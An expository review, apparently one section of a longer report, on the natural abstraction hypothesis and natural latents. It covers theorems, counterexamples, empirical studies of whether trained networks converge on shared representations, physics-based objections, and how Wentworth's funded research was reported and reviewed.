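The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and a one-bit median can't capture all of it. The exact bias does, but no finite number of flips can determine it exactly. Rounding the bias reduces the error in redundancy and increases the error in mediation. Elsewhere in the paper, Wentworth and Lorell give the bias of a die as an example of an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls. They present this as an intuition and don't calculate the errors. The figures for the coin suggest that those errors would not be small under the strict definition.

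### What the translation theorem requires

Two variables, X₁ and X₂, often have no exact natural latent. One exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. Suppose two coins match 90% of the time, and every combination of heads and tails is possible. Only constant functions of the two coins are always equal, and conditioning on a constant leaves the coins correlated, so there is no exact natural latent. Using the first coin as an approximate latent gives a redundancy error of 0.47 bits. If the coins match 99% of the time, the error falls to 0.08 bits.

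Ordinary objects cause a related problem. No single atom in a dog reveals that it is part of a dog, so "dog" isn't redundant across atoms, though it may be across larger pieces, such as a paw and an ear. When a commenter raised this, someone, probably Wentworth, agreed in reply that requiring every part to reveal the latent is too strict for most everyday concepts. Requiring only that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal the dog doesn't work either, because information can be encoded so that it is recoverable from any such sample although no single atom contains any of it.

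Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Jenner and colleagues describe two particles that are always on the same side of some point, so each particle's position reveals which side the other is on. But a physicist could instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which removes the redundancy. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which strongly favours dividing the world into neighbouring regions. The reviewers were not convinced, since physicists use centres of mass all the time.

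The choice of observables also affects whether a natural latent is interesting. If one painter covers a canvas with random green lines and another copies them exactly, the pattern of lines is a natural latent over the two canvases, though hardly anyone would need a concept for it. Human concepts may well be natural latents over some set of observables, but so are many variables that no one cares about.

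The proven error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. Grouping the observables helps, which is why Wentworth and Lorell treat a long series of die rolls as two batches.

### Why this is not a theorem about training

The proofs describe the relationship between two models that already exist. They do not involve any method of learning, including gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers a little to reduce their errors.

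Still, the theorem has a consequence for networks that read X₁, compress it through a narrow layer and predict X₂. If such a network's predictions are as good as X₁ allows, the layer contains all the information in X₁ about X₂, so it is a mediator and must determine any natural latent over X₁ and X₂. If the predictions fall short of the best possible by an average of 0.1 bits, the error in mediation is at most 0.1 bits, and the earlier bound applies.

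So a good enough predictor has to carry the information, but not necessarily in a form that anyone could find. The layer could satisfy the theorem by holding a full copy of X₁ or a scrambled version of it. Interpretability researchers are looking for something much more specific, such as one direction in the activations that tracks temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitions for why trained systems might favour natural latents. A system with little room to pass information along should tend to keep the smallest mediator, which is the natural latent when one exists. A system that must cope with missing or unreliable inputs should tend to track whatever many inputs agree on. A proof would have to show that a given training method favours such variables. No such theorem existed when Jenner and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023, so researchers have to measure whether real networks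 converge.

### When the agents almost agree

The paper's theorems allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but they still assume that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, which two real minds never do. In June 2024 Wentworth published *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, which shows by counterexample that near agreement is not enough. A "mixture" here is a model that follows one distribution most of the time and another rarely.

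An invented example shows how this can happen. X₁ and X₂ are strings of ten million random bits. Alice believes they are unrelated. Bob believes the same, except that he sees a one-in-a-million chance that X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, so their predictions differ only in that case.

Alice sees no dependence to explain, so her natural latent is a constant. Bob's latent is "unrelated" in the usual case and the full shared string in the rare one. It satisfies mediation exactly, and its redundancy errors are only about 0.00002 bits. The rare case has a one-in-a-million chance and a string of ten million bits, so Bob's latent carries, on average, about 10 bits that can't be recovered from Alice's constant. The two latents therefore don't correspond, even though each is natural by its owner's standards.

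In the comments under *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, one reader doubted that two agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this contrived way. Another questioned whether natural latents should survive every small change in a model. Physical systems sometimes need new concepts after a small change, as when water freezes. These doubts about how often the problem arises are reasonable, but alignment researchers still have no guarantee, and rare cases often matter most for safety.

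A later theorem recovers part of what was lost. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* shows that if a latent is approximately natural over a mixture of distributions, and stays so when the proportions of the mixture change, then it is approximately natural over each of those distributions. The motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's latent, which fails the condition on changing proportions because, if the rare case became as likely as the usual one, a single string would leave a full bit of uncertainty about which case had occurred.

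### Corrections in 2025 and the theory of condensation

In the abstract of a March 2025 draft of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell asked when one agent's latents could be "faithfully expressed" in terms of another's. By September, they were asking when one agent's latents would be a function of the other's, and they emphasised in the abstract that the theorems tolerate approximation errors.

A related proof turned out to be wrong. It concerned a looser form of redundancy, in which the latent need not be a function of the observables as long as X₁ and X₂ each contain nearly everything that the pair reveals about it. Wentworth and Lorell had published a proof that such a latent stays approximately redundant if it is redrawn at random using X₂ alone. In October 2025 Lorell reported that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, the critic who had called the hypothesis close to trivial, had shown that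 the proof failed. Lorell replaced it with a proof that measures the distance between probability distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, and that also covers mediation. The translation theorem was unaffected, because its proof does not involve redrawing a latent.

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation* (2025) addresses the same problem using a collection of latents, whereas a natural latent is a single variable that every observable must reveal. Each latent in the collection is attached to a particular group of observables, so one can be common to the parts of a dog and another to the parts of its left ear. Eisenstat scores a collection by how much of it someone would have to look up to answer questions about any given group. His main result is that two collections with nearly the best possible scores must contain roughly corresponding latents. This is closer to how people use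 concepts, which overlap and nest inside one another. The result still takes the division into observables as given, and it applies to minds that organise information efficiently without showing that training produces such minds.

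## Evidence that trained networks converge on human-like concepts

No theorem guarantees that training produces natural latents, so the case for convergence depends on measurements of real networks. Most of the main studies from 2024 to 2026 compared networks with one another and not with people.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here photographs and captions are the shadows, and larger models with more varied training are expected to recover more of the world behind them.

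Networks use different coordinates, and often different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't compare their activations directly. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each network places close together. They list each item's k nearest neighbours in each network, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by k. For example, suppose an image model looks at six photographs, a language model reads their captions, and k is 2. If one of a photograph's two nearest neighbours is the same in both models, that photograph scores 1/2.

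| Item | Neighbours in the image model | Neighbours in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Pine, hedge | Pine, hedge | 2 |
| Pine | Oak, hedge | Oak, hedge | 2 |
| Hedge | Oak, wall | Oak, pine | 1 |
| Wall | Hedge, bus | Hedge, oak | 1 |
| Bus | Wall, hedge | Bicycle, wall | 1 |
| Bicycle | Bus, pine | Bus, wall | 1 |

The models share 8 of 12 neighbours, which gives a score of 0.67. But each item has only five possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would score about 0.4. With n items and k neighbours counted per item, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1).

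Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with k set to 10. They also tested each model on 19 image-classification tasks and found that models that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. The mix of models makes this result hard to interpret. Sixty were ResNets, an older design, and were trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to place related items close together. Another 17 were vision transformers. If the transformers did best on the tasks, as seems likely, some of the agreement among strong models may come from their shared design.

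The comparison between images and text was a harder test. It used 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions, three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and several kinds of vision transformer. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues tried every combination of layers and kept the highest score. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16, which means fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference.

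They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Many contrastive networks are trained, in effect, to make the similarity of two items a and b match

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

plus a constant. K measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If cars and roads each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, they occur together five times as often as chance predicts. Now suppose every image has exactly one caption and every caption exactly one image. The captions then occur together exactly as often as the images do, so an ideal image network and an ideal text network would have the same similarities.

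Real captions leave things out, so the proof doesn't cover them. Huh and colleagues admit this, noting that a total solar eclipse is hard to put into words and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. They found that longer captions raised the agreement between text and images.

Their explanation of why size matters also differs from Wentworth's. They argue that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that training favours simple solutions. *Alignment By Default* argues that a network needs the concept of a tree because it is too small to simulate every molecule. Agreement that rises with size fits their explanation more directly than Wentworth's, although no real network is anywhere near large enough to test his at its limit, where a network could simulate every molecule.

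### Translation between text models

A text encoder converts a passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives passages with similar meanings similar embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a way to translate one encoder's embeddings into another's without using any passage that both had encoded.

A network called vec2vec learned to convert text embeddings between two encoders. Its training data were embeddings of a million short passages from one encoder and of a million different passages from the other. The training objective favored converted embeddings that a second network could not distinguish from real ones. It also favored conversions that preserved the relationships between passages and that roughly recovered the original embedding when it was converted there and back.

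Jha and colleagues tested whether each translated embedding was closer to its correct target than to any of 8,191 others. Across 20 combinations of five encoders, it was closest to the correct target 82–100% of the time.

Six of those combinations are weak evidence, however. They involve only GTE, Stella and E5, which are all built on an earlier network, BERT, and leaving the embedding unchanged already found the right passage 99–100% of the time. The other 14 are much better evidence, because unchanged embeddings almost never found the right passage.

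Average similarity can also be misleading. When vec2vec translated from an encoder called Granite to GTE, its translations had an average similarity of 0.87 to their targets and identified the correct target 95% of the time. A rival method reached 0.85 but almost never identified the correct target, even though it had access to the candidates.

The translations worked less well on unfamiliar text. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on passages from a set of search questions and Wikipedia answers, then tested it on patient records. The success rate fell to 8% from Granite to GTE, and to 1% from GTR, an encoder built on a different network, to E5. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts. That is a reasonable way to test whether a translation exists at all, but it gives less evidence about how easily one could be found.

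The 14 successful combinations are still some of the strongest evidence that separately trained networks have similar internal geometry. The shape of one cloud of embeddings was enough to match it to another. But the conjecture that Jha and colleagues set out to test covers only networks with the same training objective and the same type of data, and all of these encoders had learned from human writing.

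### Shared features

Nearest neighbours show how a network arranges items but not which features it uses. To find features, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. For example, one entry might be active for text about trees.

The obvious test of convergence is to train a sparse autoencoder on each of two networks and compare the dictionaries, but a mismatch is weak evidence that the networks differ. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE*, drawing on earlier work, that separately trained sparse autoencoders disagree on most features even when they differ only in their random starting points. This disagreement is also a problem for the claim that natural abstractions are discrete, because it suggests that many different sets of features can describe the same activations.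 The method may be too crude to find the right set, but in that case it can't confirm discreteness either.

Ognev and colleagues instead trained one dictionary for four language models (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3), each with about a billion parameters. All four models read the same text, and each had its own encoder and decoder. The researchers trained the system to reconstruct one model's activations from another's features.

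The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variation in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. All four models used most of the shared features to about the same extent. When features were selected separately for each model, the strengths of matching shared features were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of features the researchers matched between separate dictionaries afterwards.

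Part of this agreement comes from the training, which pushed the models' features together. Results from SPARC, an earlier method, show how large this effect can be. Its features correlated very strongly across models when they were selected jointly for all four. When they were selected separately for each model, the correlation dropped, and the dictionary explained only 25% of the variation in Gemma's activations, down from 63%. Ognev and colleagues included separate selection in training to avoid this problem. They claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested, and they treat convergence as background.

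*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a similar dictionary of 32,768 features for Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. It worked on a fifth model, OLMo, without retraining, and left only 10.6% of the variation in the shared space unexplained. For 590 candidate features, the researchers listed the inputs that activated each feature most strongly in each model and compared the lists. The median overlap, measured as shared inputs divided by all inputs on either list, was 0.569. If each list had 100 inputs, about 73 would appear on both.

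A dictionary that fits a new model without retraining is better evidence of convergence than one that fits only the models it was trained on. But all of these models are transformers trained to predict text.

### What happens with better baselines

A similarity score means little unless we know what unrelated networks would score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways larger networks can look more alike without being more alike.

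A network's width can inflate some similarity scores. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the best-known measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities among items. When a network has many dimensions and the test has few items, CKA scores can show some similarity even between random numbers. This effect grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. The nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends on k and the number of items rather than width.

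The second source of inflated scores is network depth. Researchers who compare every layer of one network with every layer of another usually report the best match. Two 10-layer networks allow 100 comparisons and two 40-layer networks allow 1,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to produce a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They randomly re-paired the images and captions 200 times and repeated the whole comparison each time, including the choice of the best layers. Shuffling destroys any real correspondence, so the shuffled scores show what size and luck alone would produce. If τ is a score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

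(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.30 becomes about 0.14.

They then repeated the original comparison for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The nearest-neighbour score hardly changed, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

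A second re-examination was less favourable. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, pointed out that in a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's "nearest" neighbours may not be very near. A photograph of a red car might be closest to one of a lorry because the collection has no other cars. Two models can both pick the lorry without agreeing on anything more specific.

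They tested this by adding more items for the models to choose from. The vision model was DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and the language model was OpenLLaMA with three billion parameters. With 1,024 items and k set to 10, the score was 0.135. With 15 million items, it was 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed far more stable as the collection grew, so its size alone did not explain the drop.

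The score didn't fall when k grew with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1%. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is fairly coarse, and the two re-examinations conflict less than they first appear to. Images and text lead to similar broad groupings, but much of the agreement disappears in comparisons among close alternatives.

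Koepke and colleagues also checked whether agreement with vision models was still rising as language models improved. They tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and extended the original trend line to predict the newer models' scores. For four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average. It did somewhat better for two benchmarks of language prediction and common sense. The vision models were fixed, however, so their limits could also have stopped the scores from rising.

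The researchers tested what the models still agreed on using photographs from ImageNet, which people have sorted into classes such as breeds of dog, and captions of up to several paragraphs. They ranked all pairs of images by similarity in each model and compared the rankings. Vision models from different families had a correlation of about 0.82. A vision model and a language model reached only 51–58% of the vision models' level of agreement, and making captions longer than 100–250 words didn't raise it much. When the researchers kept only the three main directions of variation, the correlation between images and text rose to 0.75. It fell back to 0.55 as they added the rest.

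They interpret this as shared coarse structure and different fine structure, but some of their numbers fit that description less well. Within a single class, the agreement between images and text was 77–85% of the level among vision models. Between class averages, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, the gap is about the same size within classes as between them.

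These results are worse for the Platonic hypothesis than for natural abstraction. Wentworth claimed only that minds would agree on summaries that matter at a distance, so broad agreement on cars and dogs is roughly what he would predict. But an AI system that shares only the broad outline of human concepts like "harm" or "consent" could go badly wrong in unusual cases. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) frames the question more usefully by ordering criteria for agreement by strength and considering how likely two independently trained models are to meet each one. Alignment researchers could ask which criterion a given plan needs.

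### Agreement with people

Huh and colleagues made one direct comparison with human perception, using colour. They took 20 colour words from a survey in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples, and placed each word in a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equally different to people. They then gave two language models simple sentences containing the words, such as "This color is red", and used the distances between the resulting embeddings to build a three-dimensional map, which roughly matched the human one.

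Counting which colours occurred within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs produced a similar map without using any language. This is some evidence that the arrangement comes from the world and not just from the way people talk. But colour is an easy case. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, so the photographs already reflect human vision. The comparison also covered only twenty colours, matched after rotating and stretching the maps, which is little evidence about concepts such as tools or promises.

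Huh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people and vision models largely agreed about which images looked alike, even when the models had learned without human labels. They also cite work that found similarities between networks and brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains and networks are both converging on reality, larger and more capable language models, and models trained on several types of data, should resemble brains more closely. If they don't, that would count against the Platonic hypothesis, but a closer resemblance would be hard to interpret because language models learn from text that people wrote.

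The ImageNet results involve human categories, since people chose the classes. DINOv2 was trained without the labels, yet its arrangement of the classes was fairly close to that of the language models. However, Koepke and colleagues did not ask people how similar the classes were, so this result only shows agreement between networks. There may also be no single human answer. In their illustration, the vision model matches a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while the language model matches it to a caption about the same model of car. A person could group the cars either way, depending on their purpose.

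Ognev and colleagues found that a single written description of a shared feature often worked across all four models, about as well as descriptions written for separate dictionaries. They made this comparison only for descriptions that passed a strict test of clarity. That is sensible for checking whether descriptions transfer, but it can't show that most features match human concepts, because it leaves out the features that nobody could describe clearly, which are the ones most likely to differ from human concepts.

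A better test of human-compatibility would give people and networks the same items, including borderline ones, and compare where they draw the boundaries. It would also need to report how often people agree with one another. If two people agree on 85% of the borderline cases, a network that agrees with each of them on 80% does nearly as well as a person could. The comparisons of text and image networks above don't provide that information.

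### No known test for natural latents

Neither Wentworth nor Lorell appears to have published an experiment that looked for natural latents in a trained network. An online directory of alignment research lists eight outputs for their agenda, and none is such an experiment by either man. The list does include *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by academics at MIT.

Wentworth and Lorell cite the same work in their 2025 paper, along with successful attempts to merge parts of different networks, to support the claim that modern networks "largely converge on common internal representations". They also mention how quickly babies learn words and the many human-readable features found inside networks. From this evidence they conclude that convergence is the default outcome, at least to a large extent. Huh and colleagues were more cautious about a score of 0.16, and the two re-examinations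 of 2026 appeared after Wentworth and Lorell's paper.

The published scores also measure how similarly networks arrange items, which is different from whether they share natural latents. Suppose two networks both track the temperature and pressure of a gas perfectly, but one gives temperature ten times as much weight. They will often rank different samples as most similar, though they contain the same information. A low nearest-neighbour score therefore can't refute the hypothesis, nor can a high score confirm it, since two networks could arrange items in the same way using features that satisfy neither mediation nor redundancy.

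In principle, researchers could test the theory directly by showing a network separate patches of a photograph. They would check whether the same feature can be recovered from each patch, and whether knowing that feature removes most of the information the patches give about one another. The first check is fairly easy. The second requires estimating how much information remains, which is hard for images but would be manageable in a simulated world with known probabilities. If separately trained networks represented the features that passed both checks more consistently than those that failed, the result would match a prediction of the theory that doesn't follow from the general claim that networks converge.

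### Other explanations for the agreement

Even genuine agreement between networks might come from shared training material rather than natural abstractions. Shuffling the data removes the effects of size and luck, but it doesn't remove the effect of learning from the same material.

The most obvious alternative explanation is shared training data. Large language models learn from overlapping sets of web pages. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take and share, often of things they also write about. Koepke and colleagues consider broad agreement unsurprising for this reason. The vec2vec results weaken this explanation slightly, because the passages used to learn each translation did not overlap and some of the encoders had different training sets. But those training sets still came from human writing, and the translations failed most often on specialised medical text.

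Shared design probably explains some results. The three BERT-based encoders matched almost perfectly without any translation, and nearly all the recent language models in these studies are transformers. But Huh and colleagues cite experiments that joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another, trained on different images, and found that the combination still performed well. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones. They mostly detect edges and simple patterns, and there may be only one efficient way to do that. Concepts like "dog" appear in later layers, so the best evidence for universal features is about simple ones, which matter least for alignment.

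When a model is trained on human language, its agreement with people is especially hard to interpret, because a model that predicts English has to learn English categories. Image models such as CLIP learn those categories from captions. DINOv2 is a better test because it uses no text, though people still chose what to photograph.

Huh and colleagues mention a further bias. Researchers often aim to build systems that think like people, and they favour designs that run well on existing hardware, so strange but capable systems might be possible yet never get built or published. They also accept that systems built for narrow tasks, such as predicting protein structure and steering a car, may have little in common.

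Researchers could test these explanations against one another by training two very different designs on the same simulated world, one with no human categories, and then training the same designs on two unrelated worlds, one for each design. If the networks agreed only when they shared a world, that would point to the environment, while equal agreement in both cases would point to the designs or the training method. Comparing commercial language models can't separate these causes because the models have too much in common.

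Some philosophers object to the claim that models converge on reality itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the measured agreement may reflect accidental correlations, which multiply as the space of possible correlations grows. It also proposes a more modest reading, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings share structure but argues that representations can't converge on reality because reality is not a representation. This objection is partly about wording, and the modest reading answers most of it. The modest reading would often be enough for alignment. A system whose concepts resemble ours because it learned from our data is still easier to inspect, though this gives less reassurance about systems that learn from something else.

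### Whether physics fixes the abstractions

In 2026, critics set out a different objection in detail. They questioned the hypothesis's assumption that physical systems have objectively best summaries. Physics is supposed to provide the clearest examples of such summaries, but physicists also make choices when they simplify.

Entropy is roughly a count of the microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so a gas has infinitely many arrangements, and physicists have to divide the possibilities into small cells before they can count them. Classical mechanics doesn't determine the size or shape of the cells. If a summary such as entropy depends on that choice, different observers might reasonably use different summaries.

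Theories that apply at different scales also don't always fit together. Ray optics treats light as travelling in straight lines, and wave optics should turn into ray optics as the wavelength shrinks towards zero. But at the bright curves on the floor of a swimming pool, where many rays meet, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, while wave optics predicts finite brightness with fine fringes around it. To describe those fringes well, physicists use ideas from both theories. So a mind that learned its concepts at one scale might not arrive at the concepts that work at another, even with more data.

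Defenders could point to *universality* in physics. Near certain critical points, very different materials behave the same way at large scales, regardless of their microscopic details. The critics answer that the standard explanation of universality also involves choices, such as how to group particles and which details to average away. They conclude that current networks agree because they all learned from human-scale data, collected with instruments that people designed. Systems trained on data from other scales might settle on other concepts.

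Not every choice of grouping changes the abstraction. Using smaller cells of the same shape adds a constant to the entropy, but the energy, volume and number of particles are still the quantities that predict what the gas will do later. Chaos erases the other details whichever cells a physicist uses. Similarly, many different ways of grouping particles lead to the same behaviour near a critical point, which is why physicists trust the result. An observer who chooses a grouping that hides the pattern will make worse predictions.

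The critics also note that temperature has no single microscopic basis, because a gas of molecules and a gas of light have very different parts. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because natural latents don't have to correspond to the same microscopic property everywhere. Temperature predicts which way heat will flow between the molecules and the light, so an observer who needs to predict heat flow has a reason to track temperature in both.

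The argument about scale is harder to dismiss. Wentworth accepts that his theory has to work at finite distances, where different summaries may be useful at different ranges. The hypothesis can allow a separate set of abstractions for each scale, but then it no longer implies that every capable mind will use ours. At most, it implies that a mind will learn something like our concepts if it has to predict trees, cars and people in roughly the situations where we do. That would probably cover an AI system that works closely with people, but it might not cover one that mostly designed proteins and treated people as a minor disturbance.

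### Who paid for the measurements

The small grants to Wentworth and his collaborators did not pay for the main evidence on convergence. Huh and colleagues acknowledge support from Phillip Isola's Packard and Sloan fellowships, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, two research centres connected with MIT, and US government agencies, including the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the military research agency. Gröger and colleagues had several Swiss National Science Foundation grants and support from the Swiss AI Initiative. Koepke and colleagues had funding from the German research ministry, the German Research Foundation, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. None of the three teams lists the LTFF, SFF or Lightspeed as a funder.

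The other two main studies also came from established institutions. Jha and colleagues worked at Cornell, and Ognev and colleagues worked at MBZUAI (an AI university in Abu Dhabi), the Sorbonne, Tohoku University and the Japanese research institute RIKEN.

This division of labour has some advantages. Wentworth could not easily have trained or compared dozens of large models on a stipend, and researchers with no stake in his theory had less reason to favour it. But those researchers were testing their own hypotheses and had no particular reason to measure mediation and redundancy, so the prediction most specific to the funded theory remains untested.

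## How progress was reported, reviewed and renewed

The LTFF's fund managers could assess Wentworth's work by reading his online posts, asking people they knew, and looking at his own account of the past year. They had no journal papers to go on, which a university would have partly relied on, and he had no manager, as he would have had at a company. Nobody published a thorough outside review of the work until March 2023, by which time the fund had awarded or recommended four grants to him, worth $295,000.

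### What the fund could see

The application was probably short. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a guide for people considering the same career, Wentworth wrote that each of his grant applications took about a day and that he usually got a decision in about a month. He set his own research agenda and published most of his work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

Forum readers respond quickly and sometimes raise good objections, but few check a proof line by line. In a post on redundant information, Wentworth said he would mostly ignore certain mathematical subtleties and hope that a mathematician would tidy them up later. Jenner and two colleagues observed that none had. The Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem had been public for about a year and a half before the three wrote out full formal versions. During that time, the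 LTFF made its largest confirmed grant to Wentworth.

His yearly updates were more useful to a funder than votes and comments, because in them he compared his results with his earlier plans. One reader of the 2022 update wrote that annual reflections from someone working full-time on alignment had been "sorely lacking".

### What Wentworth promised and what he delivered

Wentworth published *The Plan*, an overview of his research priorities, in December 2021. He gave it a better than even chance of solving alignment in time, and guessed that human-level AI was 10–15 years away. He put abstraction first because so many other problems depended on it. He hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then apply them to neural networks while he worked on other things.

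A year later, in *The Plan* (2022), he wrote that this "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had both tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. His search for "local" abstractions in an image-generating network had worked "quite well". He later explained that the network was small and trained on handwritten digits. He had not written up either experiment when he posted the update.

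He attributed the lost time to accepting almost every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of 2022, which he now considered a mistake, and to training newcomers at SERI MATS. He still thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead, based on his private estimate that the plan would take eight years. Theory had gone faster than he expected and practical application slower. He noted that such a gap can be a "red flag" that a theory is losing touch with reality, but he thought this one was too small to worry about yet.

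| Written at the end of | What Wentworth planned or hoped for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Algorithms for finding abstractions, ready to demonstrate by mid-2022 | He did not produce them in time |
| 2022 | A paper on a new proof about the form of abstractions, and algorithms based on it | By March 2023 the proof appeared to have failed |
| 2023 | A "grand theorem" linking structures inside networks to structures in the world | He was still looking for the main ideas at the end of 2025 |
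| 2024 | Another project with an image-generating network | He did not mention it in the next update |
| 2025 | A "next foothold" beyond natural latents | Too early to say |

The second row shows how little a funder could infer from a confident report. Wentworth's update described the proof as satisfying, and he planned to build algorithms from it next. A manager who read only that update would have believed the theory was ready for use. Within four months, Jenner and colleagues had gathered from private correspondence with Wentworth that the proof didn't work.

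The tool he was promising also changed. The "abstraction thermometer" of 2021 was meant to work from a simulation and provide an independent check on networks. *The Plan* (2023) describes a "pragmascope", which would start from a network instead. A researcher would train the network on some environment, find the internal structures that the grand theorem picks out, and translate them into a form people can read. This might be very useful, but it couldn't provide the independent check, because it assumes that those structures match natural abstractions in the environment.

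At the end of 2024, Wentworth reported that he had largely given up hope that the whole field would soon settle on a shared approach. He now put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He was happier with his own results, which he thought far exceeded what he would have expected in 2020 from two people. But he and Lorell estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track.

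In the latest update in *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) described natural latents as "the first core mathematical piece of the future theory". He and Lorell had moved most of their effort to finding the next piece, work he called very exploratory. They still didn't know, for example, how a mind should represent the information in a natural latent, or how to derive the laws that relate high-level variables to one another.

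His original eight-year estimate allowed about three years for the core concepts and five for putting them into practice. After four years, the theory was clearly behind that schedule, though the comparison is rough because he had expected the two stages to overlap. One commenter on the 2025 update thought he was not making much progress relative to how close he believed he was. Another thought natural latents had improved the understanding of "some extremely toy cases". There was also high praise in the thread, where one commenter ranked him third among alignment philosophers, after Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

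Wentworth's reports seem more reliable as accounts of what had happened than as forecasts. He admitted failures that outsiders would not have noticed, including the unpublished attempt in the Game of Life. But he also chose the standard for judging each year, and a year without the promised algorithms could still count as on schedule.

### The two reviews of March 2023

Jenner and colleagues agreed that abstraction matters for alignment and were glad someone was working on it, but they doubted that Wentworth's theoretical approach was a good way to find out whether networks share human concepts. In April, September and December 2021, he had sounded optimistic about running experiments soon, but almost two years after he announced the project there had been no major ones. Interpretability researchers were already making progress on the same question. The reviewers were unsure whether Wentworth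 was much closer to a test than when he started, though they said the connection between his work and a test might be clearer to him than it was in his public writing.

They also rejected the claim that the core theory was "80% nailed down", since they counted several unsolved problems as part of that core.

The reviewers first criticized his method for being imprecise. A critic can refute a precise claim with a single counterexample, but has to disprove every version of a claim that could mean several slightly different things. Precision also helps readers distinguish what has been proved from what is speculation. The reviewers also wanted more experiments and more engagement with existing research. Statisticians, neuroscientists and philosophers had worked on related ideas, and explaining the connections would have helped them judge what was new.

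Wentworth could have left some of these tasks to others. The reviewers accepted that this can work well, and cited the invention of the transistor, which combined people with different strengths. But it works only if somebody does the other tasks, and the reviewers thought researchers should not count on others to formalise, explain or test their ideas.

The reviewers had met Wentworth to confirm that they understood him and had shown him a draft, so this was not anonymous peer review. Lang did his part as a scholar at SERI MATS, where Wentworth was a mentor. The LTFF had supported that programme in 2022 and so indirectly helped produce the most detailed criticism of its own grantee, although nothing suggests that it asked for the review.

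Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, published a shorter and harsher review twelve days later. He had hoped for a theory like this and had independently developed a similar idea at MIRI some years earlier. He had also questioned Wentworth at length, including on a trip together that airline problems stretched to about 36 hours. He credited Wentworth with good intuitions and a willingness to tackle the whole problem, but found his technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely.

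One of Soares's examples concerned a different part of Wentworth's work, his argument that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents are, partly because a market can turn down a sure gain. Suppose Alice refuses a deal in which she loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Bob then refuses a deal with the amounts reversed. Accepting both deals would have left each of them $2 richer. Soares replied that two capable traders would see this and arrange to accept both deals, or would compensate each other privately.

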